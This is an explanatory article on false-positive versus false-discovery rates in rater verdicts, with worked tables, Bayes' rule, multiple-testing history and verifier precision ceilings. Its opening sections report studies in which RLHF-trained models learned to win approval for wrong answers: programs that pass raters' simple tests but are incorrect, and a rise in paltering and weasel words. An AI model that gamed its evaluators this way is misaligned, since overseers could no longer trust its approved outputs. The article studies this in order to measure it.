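# False-positive rate and false-discovery rate in studies of raters approving wrong answers

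## Two error rates from one table of rater verdicts

The false-positive rate and the false-discovery rate both measure how often people approve wrong answers. The false-positive rate is the number of wrong answers people approved divided by the number of all wrong answers, and the false-discovery rate is that same count divided by the number of all approved answers. The two rates can differ greatly on the same set of judgements. Researchers need a measure like these when they study whether training has made a language model better at misleading the people who check its work.

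### How human approval trains and tests a language model

Developers commonly adjust language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use human feedback because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls data on people's preferences a proxy signal, meaning a substitute for the exact scoring rule that developers lack.

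*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the procedure into two parts. In reward modelling, people rank answers, and developers use the rankings to fit a separate reward model that gives each answer a numerical score. They usually assume a Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between the two answers' scores. In fine-tuning, the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable.

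Developers also use raters, people who judge whether a model's output is correct, to test the result of training. Raters are slow and expensive, so developers often use a verifier, an automatic stand-in such as a reward model, a second language model acting as judge, or a set of unit tests (short checks that run a program on a given input and compare its result with the expected one). To measure the effect of training, researchers compare checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at particular points in its training. The simplest design compares one checkpoint from before RLHF with one from after, and the raters do not know which one produced the output they are judging.

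A rater's verdict counts as a mistake when it disagrees with the gold label, the reference verdict on whether an output is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two kinds of gold label. For questions about long reading passages, three to five people without a time limit had settled the right answer. For programming problems, an output was correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, 34 on average. The raters had only three minutes for a question and ten for a program. Gold labels can also be wrong, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, but they rest on far more checking than a rater can do in ten minutes.

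The reward in RLHF is an automatic prediction of human approval, so an answer can score well by being correct or by looking correct. On a task so hard that raters miss errors, both kinds of answer score equally well, and training reinforces whatever features raise the score. Wen and colleagues distinguish between correctness, the ratings that hurried people give, and the automatic proxy for human ratings that drives the training. Because developers build the proxy to imitate raters, it inherits the raters' weaknesses, including a readiness to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Training can then raise the proxy score and the human ratings without improving correctness, even if no developer intends this. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

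Their programming experiment shows one way this happens. In a pilot, raters mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. To imitate this, the researchers set the training reward so that a program earned it by passing the two simplest unit tests for its problem. After training, the model produced incorrect programs that could pass all three to five tests a rater wrote, even though those tests were not used in training. Incorrect programs from the earlier checkpoint typically failed the rater's first test. Human approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed.

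*Machine Bullshit* (2025) adds evidence in the same direction, using measures of satisfaction and style. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's responses earned the top evaluator rating of 5, a 48% increase from the baseline. On one of the study's benchmarks, all four of the misleading habits it tracked became more frequent: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). These results make the mechanism more plausible, but they do not establish how often evaluators approved wrong answers.

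Rater exploitation is training that makes a model's wrong outputs more likely to win approval. A rise in approval alone doesn't prove it, because a model that gives more correct answers will also win more approval. Detecting it requires comparing verdicts with gold labels, and a four-cell table holds all the information in that comparison.

### The table and the rates it yields

A hypothetical rater approves 90% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones. A model produces 1,000 outputs, 500 correct and 500 incorrect according to the gold labels. The rater approves 450 of the correct outputs and 150 of the incorrect ones.

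| | Correct by gold label | Incorrect by gold label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater approves | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Rater rejects | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

An approval is called a "positive" verdict, a term borrowed from medical testing. The 150 wrong outputs that raters approved are therefore false positives, and the 450 correct outputs they approved are true positives.

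Neth, Gradwohl and colleagues (2021), in *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix*, distinguish the many measures that different fields derive from such a table by whether they are read down a column, along a row or along a diagonal. Each direction has its own denominator. Here, the columns show how many outputs the rater approved in each group, 450 of the 500 correct ones and 150 of the 500 incorrect ones. The top row shows that the 600 approvals consist of 450 correct outputs and 150 incorrect ones. The diagonal from top right to bottom left contains the verdicts that disagree with the gold label, 150 wrong approvals and 50 wrong rejections.

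| Rate | Question | As a probability | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (c) | What share of all outputs is correct? | P(correct) | 500 / 1,000 = 50% |
| Approval rate (A) | What share of all outputs does the rater approve? | P(approved) | 600 / 1,000 = 60% |
| True-positive rate (t) | Of the correct outputs, what share does the rater approve? | P(approved, given correct) | 450 / 500 = 90% |
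| False-positive rate (f) | Of the incorrect outputs, what share does the rater approve? | P(approved, given incorrect) | 150 / 500 = 30% |
| False-discovery rate | Of the approved outputs, what share is incorrect? | P(incorrect, given approved) | 150 / 600 = 25% |
| Precision | Of the approved outputs, what share is correct? | P(correct, given approved) | 450 / 600 = 75% |
| Evaluation error rate (E) | On what share of all outputs does the verdict differ from the gold label? | P(verdict differs from gold label) | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |

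Four of the seven rates are conditional probabilities, which means each describes what happens within one group of outputs, the condition named after "given". The other three cover all 1,000 outputs and have no condition. Precision and the false-discovery rate always add up to 100% because together they account for the same 600 approvals.

"Accuracy" can refer to the model or to the rater. The 50% accuracy in the table is the model's. Neth and colleagues use the word, as writers on diagnostic tests generally do, for the share of verdicts that agree with the truth. For the imaginary rater, that share is 80%, or one minus the evaluation error rate.

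Neither the approval rate nor the evaluation error rate can replace the false-positive rate and the false-discovery rate. This lenient rater approves 60% of outputs from a model that is right half the time, but a faultless rater would also approve 60% from a model that is right 60% of the time. The evaluation error rate combines wrong approvals with wrong rejections. If a stricter rater judged the same outputs, wrongly rejecting 150 correct ones and wrongly approving only 50 incorrect ones, the evaluation error rate would still be 20%. However, the false-positive rate would be 50 of 500, or 10%, and the false-discovery rate 50 of 400, or 12.5%, so anyone worried about convincing wrong answers would much prefer the stricter rater.

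### The same count under reversed conditions

In the usual notation, where a vertical bar means "given", the false-positive rate is P(approved | incorrect) and the false-discovery rate is P(incorrect | approved). Both rates have the same numerator, the 150 wrong outputs that raters approved. The denominator is the 500 wrong outputs for the false-positive rate and the 600 approved outputs for the false-discovery rate.

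A short formula links the two:

P(incorrect | approved) = P(approved | incorrect) × P(incorrect) / P(approved)

With the figures from the example, the false-discovery rate is 0.30 × 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.25. The two rates are equal only when the number of wrong outputs equals the total number of outputs the rater approves, or when the rater approves no wrong outputs and both rates are zero. The formula also includes the share of incorrect outputs, which is one minus the model's accuracy, so a change in accuracy can change the false-discovery rate even if the rater behaves exactly as before.

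The two rates are easy to confuse because they sound alike in English. In the example, "the rater approved 30% of the wrong outputs" is true, but "30% of the rater's approvals were wrong" is false. A phrase like "a 30% rate of wrong approvals" could mean either. Here the rates are 30% and 25%, so confusing them gives an error of five percentage points, which might go unnoticed. In other tables the error is much larger, and the best-known case comes from medicine.

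Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, studied how physicians use a mammogram, an X-ray test for breast cancer, when deciding whether to biopsy a breast mass. Eddy asked an informal group of about 100 physicians how likely it was that a woman with a positive mammogram had cancer. Galloway (2011), in *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry*, gives the figures. The woman had a 1% risk of cancer before the test, which is positive for 79.2% of women who have cancer and negative for 90.4% of women who do not. About 95 of the physicians put the probability at about 75%, but the correct answer is 7.7%.

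Counts make the answer easy to check. Neth and colleagues work through a version with slightly rounded figures, for 1,000 women:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 8 | 95 | 103 |
| Negative test | 2 | 895 | 897 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 103 women with a positive test, 8 have cancer, which is just under 8%. The physicians' answer of 75% is far from that but close to 79.2%, the probability of a positive test given cancer. They appear to have reversed the condition in the question. Psychologists call this mistake the inverse fallacy, and it tends to occur with base-rate neglect, which here means ignoring how rare the disease is.

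The same table shows how much a false-positive rate can differ from a false-discovery rate. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 test positive, a false-positive rate of 9.6%. Of the 103 women who test positive, those same 95 do not have cancer, a false-discovery rate of 92%. Both rates are correct, but a reader who took the 9.6% to mean that about one in ten positive results is a false alarm would be wrong, because about nine in ten are.

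Eddy's 95 in 100 comes from an informal poll, so it is weak evidence of how common the mistake is among physicians. Later studies with more careful records find the mistake less uniform. Galloway gave pathologists a problem with nearly the same numbers, in which a tissue stain pointed to a tumour that had been 1% likely beforehand. The correct probability after the stain was 7.5%. The 43 consultants who answered gave estimates from 0% to 100%, with a median of 10% and a mean of 29.7%. About 38% gave at least double the correct figure, and 33% gave half of it or less. Reversing the condition would explain the cluster of very high answers but not the low ones.

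People still find these problems difficult. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave eight of them to 30 physicians and 56 students. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of the answers were wrong. On the breast cancer problem, where participants only had to pick one of four options, 69% of the physicians picked a wrong one. On a score that also accounted for confidence, the physicians as a group did not do significantly better than the students, though specialists and senior physicians did better than junior ones.

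Changing the form of the numbers does seem to help. Neth and colleagues cite pooled results in which 4% of answers to the mammogram problem were correct when people received the figures as probabilities, 24% when they received counts of women, and 36% when they received only the two counts that the answer requires. That is a good reason to set out rater verdicts as counts before turning them into percentages, although most people still answered incorrectly with the shortest version.

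### Where the term "false-discovery rate" comes from

The term "false-discovery rate" comes from the statistics of multiple testing. A laboratory that screens hundreds of chemicals for a possible drug runs hundreds of statistical tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the chemical has no effect, and the researchers reject it when the data fit it poorly. Some of these rejections will be wrong by chance. The traditional remedy was to limit the chance of making even one false rejection across all the tests, but this requires such strong evidence in each test that many real effects go undetected.

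Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed to limit the proportion of flukes among the rejections instead. They took the name from Soric (1989), who had equated a rejected hypothesis with a "statistical discovery". If V is the number of null hypotheses that researchers reject wrongly and S the number that they reject rightly, the proportion of false discoveries is

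Q = V / (V + S)

with Q set to zero if there are no rejections. Benjamini and Hochberg defined the false discovery rate as the expectation of Q, roughly its average over many repetitions of the whole set of tests. They had to work with an expectation because nobody who runs the tests knows which null hypotheses are true. V and S remain hidden even after the data are in, and so does Q. What a statistician can do is choose a rule for rejecting hypotheses that keeps the expectation below a set level, such as 5%, and the paper supplied a rule of this kind for independent tests.

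For raters, an approval corresponds to a discovery, and an approved wrong output corresponds to a false discovery. Gold labels show which approvals are wrong, whereas a statistician cannot see which discoveries are false. In the running example, V is 150 and S is 450, so Q is 150 of 600, or 25%, with nothing left to infer about those 1,000 outputs. The textbook chapter *False Discovery Rate Control* calls this quantity the false discovery proportion and treats its expected value as what a testing rule controls. By that usage, the 25% is a proportion and not a rate. When "false-discovery rate" describes raters, it means the observed proportion, which is the share of the outputs they approved that the gold labels mark as incorrect.

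## How model accuracy moves the false-discovery rate

The false-discovery rate depends on the model's accuracy (c) and the rater's true-positive rate (t) and false-positive rate (f). If t and f stay fixed, the false-discovery rate falls as c rises.

### The formula, step by step

Suppose a model produces N outputs.

1. A share c of the outputs is correct, so there are cN correct outputs and (1 − c)N incorrect ones.
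2. The rater approves a share t of the correct outputs, which makes ctN correct approvals.
3. The rater approves a share f of the incorrect outputs, which makes (1 − c)fN wrong approvals.
4. Together, the rater's approvals number ctN + (1 − c)fN.

Dividing the wrong approvals by all the approvals cancels N:

false-discovery rate = (1 − c)f / (ct + (1 − c)f)

For the imaginary rater and a model that is right half the time, the false-discovery rate is (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%, which matches the table of counts.

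The denominator, ct + (1 − c)f, is the approval rate. People who use a language model as a verifier often report its approval rate as if it were the accuracy of the model under test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines the resulting error. Its main example is a verifier with the same rates as the imaginary rater, 90% and 30%. This verifier's approval rate overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time and understates it above that point. At exactly 75%, wrong approvals and wrong rejections each make up 7.5% of outputs and cancel out, so the approval rate equals the accuracy even though one approval in ten is wrong.

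### The odds form

A second version of the formula separates the model's contribution from the rater's. It uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 25% corresponds to odds of 0.25 / 0.75, or one to three. Dividing the wrong approvals by the correct approvals gives the odds that an approved output is wrong:

odds that an approved output is wrong = (1 − c)/c × f/t

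Before the rater judges an output, the odds that it is wrong are (1 − c)/c. These odds are 4 for a model that is right 20% of the time and 1 for a model that is right half the time. An approval multiplies the odds by f/t, the rater's approval rate for wrong outputs divided by the approval rate for correct ones. For the imaginary rater, f/t is 0.30 / 0.90, so an approval cuts the odds of error to a third of what they were, whatever the model's accuracy. The false-discovery rate is the resulting odds divided by one plus those odds.

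*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) applies the same rule to verifiers, but with the odds inverted. The odds that an accepted answer is correct equal the odds before the check multiplied by t/f, which is 3 for the imaginary rater.

At a given accuracy, the false-discovery rate depends only on the ratio of f to t. A stricter rater who approved 60% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect ones would have the same false-discovery rate as the imaginary rater at every accuracy, despite approving a third fewer wrong outputs. Two raters with equal false-discovery rates on the same model can therefore differ a lot in the share of wrong outputs they approve.

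### One rater at four levels of accuracy

The next table keeps the imaginary rater fixed and changes only the model. Each row describes 1,000 outputs.

| Accuracy | Correct outputs approved | Incorrect outputs approved | False-positive rate | False-discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 30% | 240 / 420 = 57% |
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 30% | 150 / 600 = 25% |
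| 80% | 720 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 30% | 60 / 780 = 7.7% |
| 95% | 855 of 950 | 15 of 50 | 30% | 15 / 870 = 1.7% |

The false-discovery rate falls by a factor of about 33 from the top row to the bottom row, even though the rater's false-positive rate stays the same. Wrong approvals fall to a sixteenth because there are fewer wrong outputs to approve, and total approvals roughly double because there are more correct ones.

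As model accuracy rises, each additional point of accuracy lowers the false-discovery rate by less. The rate falls by 32 percentage points between 20% and 50% accuracy but by only 6 between 80% and 95%, although that is still a fall of more than three quarters. At high accuracy, the false-discovery rate is close to the model's error rate multiplied by f/t. For this rater f/t is one third, so a 5% error rate gives 1.67%, against an exact value of 1.72%. The false-discovery rate is higher than the false-positive rate for weak models and lower for strong ones. For this rater, the two are equal, at 30%, when the model is right 43.75% of the time.

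*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared judges that flag policy violations in model responses. Here a flag corresponds to an approval, and a violation to a correct output. Of the 1,000 responses, 8.3% were violations. One judge flagged 76% of the violations and 15% of the harmless responses, so its false-positive rate was 15%, but its false-discovery rate was 68%. If half the responses had been violations, the same flagging rates would have produced a false-discovery rate of about 16%.

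The false-discovery rate depends on model accuracy, so a rate measured on one set of outputs doesn't carry over to a set with a different accuracy. Lee and colleagues simulated this by fixing the accuracy of the outputs under test at 50% and varying the accuracy of the human-labelled set they used to correct the verifier's errors from 25% to 75%. With their verifier's rates, precision is 50% when accuracy is 25% and 90% when accuracy is 75%. Corrections that reused the labelled set's precision gave biased results whenever the two sets differed in accuracy. A correction that reused the true-positive and false-positive rates stayed unbiased, because the simulation assumed those rates were the same for both sets.

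### The extremes, and a rater who cannot tell the difference

At 0% accuracy every output is wrong, so even a strict rater has a false-discovery rate of 100% if they approve at least one output. At 100% accuracy no output is wrong, so the false-discovery rate is zero even for a rater who approves everything. The false-positive rate is then undefined because its denominator, the number of wrong outputs, is zero.

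If a rater approves correct and incorrect outputs equally often, f/t is 1 and approval leaves the odds of error unchanged. The false-discovery rate then equals the model's error rate, 1 − c. For example, a rater who approved a random 60% of outputs from a model that is right half the time would have the same approval rate as the imaginary rater, but half of this rater's approvals would be wrong, compared with a quarter of the imaginary rater's.

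The model's error rate is therefore a natural benchmark for the false-discovery rate. A rate below it means the rater approves correct outputs more readily than incorrect ones, and a rate above it means the reverse. Without that benchmark, readers can learn little about the rater from a low false-discovery rate. A person who approved outputs at random from a model with 95% accuracy would have a false-discovery rate of 5%, below the 25% of the imaginary rater judging a model with 50% accuracy.

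### The identity from the dispute over risk scores

The same relationship was at the centre of a dispute about criminal justice. COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe, scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of defendants with that score reoffended in each.

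Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true of the same scores, using the identity

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of people who reoffend, and PPV (positive predictive value) is another name for precision. FPR is the false-positive rate, and FNR is the false-negative rate, which is one minus the true-positive rate. To apply the identity to raters, replace reoffending with being correct and a high-risk score with an approval:

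f = c/(1 − c) × (false-discovery rate / precision) × t

This is the odds form solved for f. For the imaginary rater, when the model is 50% accurate, f is 1 × (0.25 / 0.75) × 0.9 = 30%.

In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the factor p/(1 − p) is about 1.6 times as large for black defendants. With equal precision and equal true-positive rates in both groups, the score's false-positive rate would also have to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because the true-positive rate was also higher in that group. Chouldechova's result rules out a score with equal precision and equal error rates in both groups when the groups reoffend at different rates. It doesn't settle whether the scores were fair, which the paper treats as a social and ethical question.

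Two checkpoints with different accuracies are like the two groups of defendants. If raters approve correct outputs equally often at both checkpoints, the false-positive rate and the false-discovery rate cannot both stay the same, except in two trivial cases. If raters approve no wrong outputs, both rates are zero at any accuracy, and if they approve only wrong outputs, the false-discovery rate is 100% at any accuracy.

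Chouldechova lists three ways to adjust a classifier when the groups differ. Each lets one rate vary between the groups so that the other two can match. The table shows each adjustment for a model whose accuracy rises from 50% to 60%.

| | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | False-discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 50% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Later, if the false-discovery rate changes | 60% | 90% | 30% | 18% |
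| Later, if the false-positive rate changes | 60% | 90% | 45% | 25% |
| Later, if the true-positive rate changes | 60% | 60% | 30% | 25% |

The false-discovery rate can therefore stay the same while raters approve a much larger share of the wrong answers. With a bigger gain in accuracy, the false-discovery rate may have to fall. At 80% accuracy, raters who approved 90% of correct answers and every wrong one would still have a false-discovery rate of only 22%.

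### What "does not depend on accuracy" means

The false-positive rate is calculated from wrong outputs alone, so it does not depend arithmetically on accuracy. Adding 1,000 correct outputs to the original 1,000 raises accuracy from 50% to 75%. The rater has still approved 150 of the same 500 wrong outputs, so the false-positive rate remains 30%, while the false-discovery rate drops from 25% to 10%. Real training can also change the false-positive rate, because it can change the wrong outputs and how the rater judges them.

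*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat a medical test's true-positive and false-positive rates as stable for practical purposes, but notes that they can vary with how common the disease is. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models one way this happens. In the model, disease begins at a fixed threshold on a continuous scale, and the population's average on that scale shifts. As disease becomes more common, both rates rise. Similarly, if wrong answers range from hopeless to nearly right, a more accurate model's remaining mistakes may be closer to correct and harder to spot.

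Similarly, in Han's model of verifiers, each wrong answer has its own probability of acceptance, so the false-positive rate is an average over the wrong answers that the rated model produces. Suppose a rater approves 10% of obvious errors and 70% of subtle ones. With 200 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, the rater approves 90 of 300, or 30%. If the rated model stops making half of the obvious errors, the rater approves 80 of the remaining 200, or 40%, even though the rater's chance of approving any given answer hasn't changed.

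A verifier's false-positive rate can rise when the answers come from a stronger model. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's answers to problems with known solutions. On mathematics problems, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B approved 32% of the incorrect answers from a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 83% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same general pattern. The weaker models' mistakes more often included visible slips such as self-contradictions, while the stronger models tended to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. The study used language models as verifiers and compared different models rather than checkpoints of one model, so it doesn't measure how much human raters' false-positive rates change during training.

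The false-positive rate can also differ between models of almost equal accuracy. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested two models whose accuracy on engineering questions differed by 1.2 percentage points. One verifier, Mistral Large, approved 36% of the wrong answers from Gemma 3 12B but only 20% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. A second verifier showed no clear difference. Fiedler's results give reason to doubt the assumption in Lee and colleagues' simulation that a verifier's rates carry over from one set of outputs to another. On biology questions, Fiedler corrected both models' estimated accuracy using Mistral Large's rates on Qwen's answers. This put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen, when it was really 4.8 points ahead.

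Human raters may also change their standards depending on how often they see errors. In visual search tasks, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and they usually raise fewer false alarms. *How one block of trials influences the next* attributes most of this low-prevalence effect to people becoming more reluctant to report a target. A rater's targets are errors, so if a more accurate model makes errors rarer, the rater could approve a larger share of those that remain. A meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found that people's standards shifted more when target frequency varied more, and that feedback strengthened the shift. However, *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* cites experiments in which people became more willing to report rare targets, and the direction of the shift depended on whether they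 were told after each judgement if they had been right. These studies used images, and checking a program or a long argument is a different task, so even the direction of any such effect on raters of language models is uncertain.

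## Choosing the rate that fits the question

The right measure depends on what someone wants to decide. The imaginary rater wrongly approved 150 of 1,000 outputs from a model with 50% accuracy. Those 150 approvals can be expressed as three different percentages, each suited to a different question.

| Question | Who asks it | What they decide | Measure | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do wrong answers fool raters more often? | Researchers who study the effects of training | Whether to change the training reward or give raters more help | False-positive rate, f | 150 / 500 = 30% |
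| How far can users trust an approved answer? | People who use approved outputs | Whether to act on an approval or check again | False-discovery rate | 150 / 600 = 25% |
| How much wrong work does training reward? | Developers who train on approvals | Whether the approvals are clean enough to train on | Wrong approvals as a share of all outputs, (1 − c)f | 150 / 1,000 = 15% |

Researchers who ask whether wrong answers have become more convincing need a rate that doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong. For this purpose, Wen and colleagues use the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters approve.

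A programmer who merges code after a reviewer has passed it, however, never sees the rejected programs and wants to know what share of the passed ones are faulty. If the reviewer is the imaginary rater, that share is 1.7% for a model with 95% accuracy and 57% for a model with 20% accuracy. A second check may be a waste of time in the first case and essential in the second.

A verifier that misses most mistakes can still have a low false-discovery rate. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models as judges of feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically also approved more than 75% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with approval rates of exactly 96% and 75% would therefore have a false-discovery rate of about 6%. A student could reasonably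 trust the feedback it approved, but mainly because so little of the feedback was invalid in the first place.

### What wrong approvals do in training

Developers who reward a model for each approved output care about all of its outputs, because each one can change the model. For the imaginary rater, wrong approvals make up 24% of all outputs when the model is 20% accurate, 15% when it is 50% accurate and 6% when it is 80% accurate. This share measures how often training rewards a wrong answer, but it doesn't determine the direction in which training changes the model.

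Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed whether training makes correct outputs more or less common under GRPO, a method that compares each output's reward with the average for a group of outputs to the same prompt. Suppose an approval earns a reward of 1 and a rejection 0. If 20% of outputs are correct, the imaginary rater's average reward is 0.42. Correct outputs earn 0.90 on average and wrong outputs 0.30, so training makes correct outputs more common, even though 240 of every 420 rewards go to wrong ones.

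In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, the direction of learning depends only on the sign of Youden's index, t − f, where t is the rate at which the rater approves correct answers and f is the rate at which it approves wrong ones. Wrong outputs die out if t is larger, with the rater's mistakes mainly slowing the process, and take over if f is larger. Rad and colleagues checked this by training a small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards. Its accuracy on new problems rose when t exceeded f and fell when f exceeded t.

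The result offers only limited reassurance about rater exploitation, because the simplest version of the analysis gives every wrong output the same chance of approval. If raters approved one kind of wrong output 95% of the time, it would earn more reward than correct outputs do, and by the same logic training would make it more common, even if the average false-positive rate were far below 90%. Developers therefore need to know which errors raters approve, as well as how much wrong work is rewarded in total.

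### The precision ceiling

The false-discovery rate matters most when a system discards everything except the approved outputs. Many systems ask a model for repeated attempts until a verifier accepts one, then return that one. Han notes that the returned answer has always passed the check, so the verifier's precision is the share of returned answers that are correct.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of success for a system that makes N attempts at one task and submits a randomly chosen one from those the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the system fails. Choosing at random gives the same chance of success as taking the first accepted attempt, which makes the derivation short:

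1. The verifier accepts an attempt with probability A, its approval rate. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability ct.
2. For attempt number k to be the first accepted one and also correct, the verifier must reject the k − 1 attempts before it. The probability is (1 − A)^(k − 1) × ct.
3. Adding these probabilities for the attempts from 1 to N gives

P(success) = (ct / A) × (1 − (1 − A)^N)

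The fraction ct/A is the precision. The other factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, which approaches 1 as N grows. Success therefore levels off at the precision, which Iyengar calls the precision ceiling.

Suppose a model solves a task on 20% of its attempts, and a verifier, like the imaginary rater, approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Then A is 0.42 and the precision is 0.18 / 0.42, or 43%.

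| Attempts | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance that the system submits a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% |
| 4 | 59% | 38% |
| 8 | 83% | 42% |
| 16 | 97% | 43% |

With 16 attempts, the model almost certainly produces a correct answer, but the system still submits a wrong one more than half the time. More attempts would barely help. Halving the verifier's false-positive rate to 15% would help much more, raising the system's maximum accuracy to 60%.

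*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) derives the same ceiling for a verifier that accepts every correct answer, and concludes that wrong approvals cap success while wrong rejections only delay it. This is true of a verifier that makes only one kind of mistake. If it makes both, wrong rejections also lower the ceiling, because precision depends on the ratio of f to t. In the example, cutting the true-positive rate from 90% to 45% would lower the ceiling from 43% to 27%.

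Iyengar's data on repeated checking show how the ratio affects precision. The verifier was a judge drawn at random from eight language models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one call to a judge accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. A majority vote over nine calls accepted 95.5% of correct answers and 53.4% of wrong ones. Approvals of wrong answers grew by the larger factor, so precision across all answers fell slightly, and the system's measured success hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further votes could correct little. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut approvals of wrong answers by a quarter and raised approvals of correct ones by 7%. With 64 attempts per question, success rose by 4.8 percentage points.

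The formula applies to a single task, so a system's overall ceiling is the average of the ceilings for its tasks. That average can be well below the precision of all approvals pooled. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half the tasks and 20% of the time on the rest. The imaginary rater's pooled precision is 75%, but the ceiling is 92% for the easy tasks and 43% for the hard ones, an average of 68%. The pooled figure is too high because easy tasks supply most of the approvals, while the system returns at most one answer per task.

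The formula also assumes that attempts at a task are independent. This assumption fails when the model uses the verifier's feedback to revise its next attempt, because it can then find outputs that exploit the verifier's weaknesses. A precision measured on isolated outputs may then not hold. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) offers a stopping rule for this case, which keeps the expected share of wrong outputs among the accepted ones below a maximum that the user sets. The rule controls this expected share, which is the false-discovery rate in Benjamini and Hochberg's sense, because the system has no gold labels while it runs.

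High precision can be the wrong goal for a system with only one attempt. Iyengar examined an agent that repairs real software issues and uses a language model to verify its repairs. Submitting every first attempt resolved 32.5% of the issues. Submitting only those that scored above 0.5 resolved 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no second try.

### When raters become more lenient

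A rise in the false-positive rate suggests that wrong answers have become more convincing, but it can also mean that raters have become more lenient. More lenient raters will approve more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

Signal detection theory describes the difference. It assumes that a rater forms an impression of how suspicious an output looks and rejects the output if the impression passes some cut-off, called the criterion. Leniency is a matter of where the criterion lies. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the rater's impressions of correct and wrong outputs are. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work. In terms of approvals, its formula for sensitivity is

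d′ = Φ⁻¹(t) − Φ⁻¹(f)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. For the imaginary rater, d′ is 1.28 − (−0.52), or 1.8. The next table compares two ways in which this rater's false-positive rate could rise from 30% to 44%.

| | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | d′ | False-discovery rate at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rater | 90% | 30% | 1.8 | 25% |
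| Rater becomes more lenient | 95% | 44% | 1.8 | 32% |
| Wrong outputs become more convincing | 90% | 44% | 1.4 | 33% |

The last two rows have the same false-positive rate and nearly the same false-discovery rate, but their true-positive rates differ. Researchers should therefore read the true-positive rate alongside the false-positive rate.

Raters can sensibly be more lenient when a model is better. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the best criterion depends on how much each kind of mistake matters and how common errors are. If both kinds matter equally and the model is 50% accurate, a rater should reject an output when its features are more likely in a wrong output than in a correct one. If the model is 80% accurate, the rater should reject an output only when its features are more than four times as likely in a wrong output. A rater who adjusted in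 this way would approve a larger share of the wrong outputs even if they were no more convincing.

An experiment with 308 people shows why both rates matter. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), each participant answered eight factual questions after seeing a reply from a fictional AI system. Half of the replies were wrong. The replies came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Agreeing with a reply counts as approving it, and the last column below is calculated from the two agreement rates.

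| Reply came with | Agreed with correct replies | Agreed with wrong replies | False-discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 54% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 51% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 48% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 49% |

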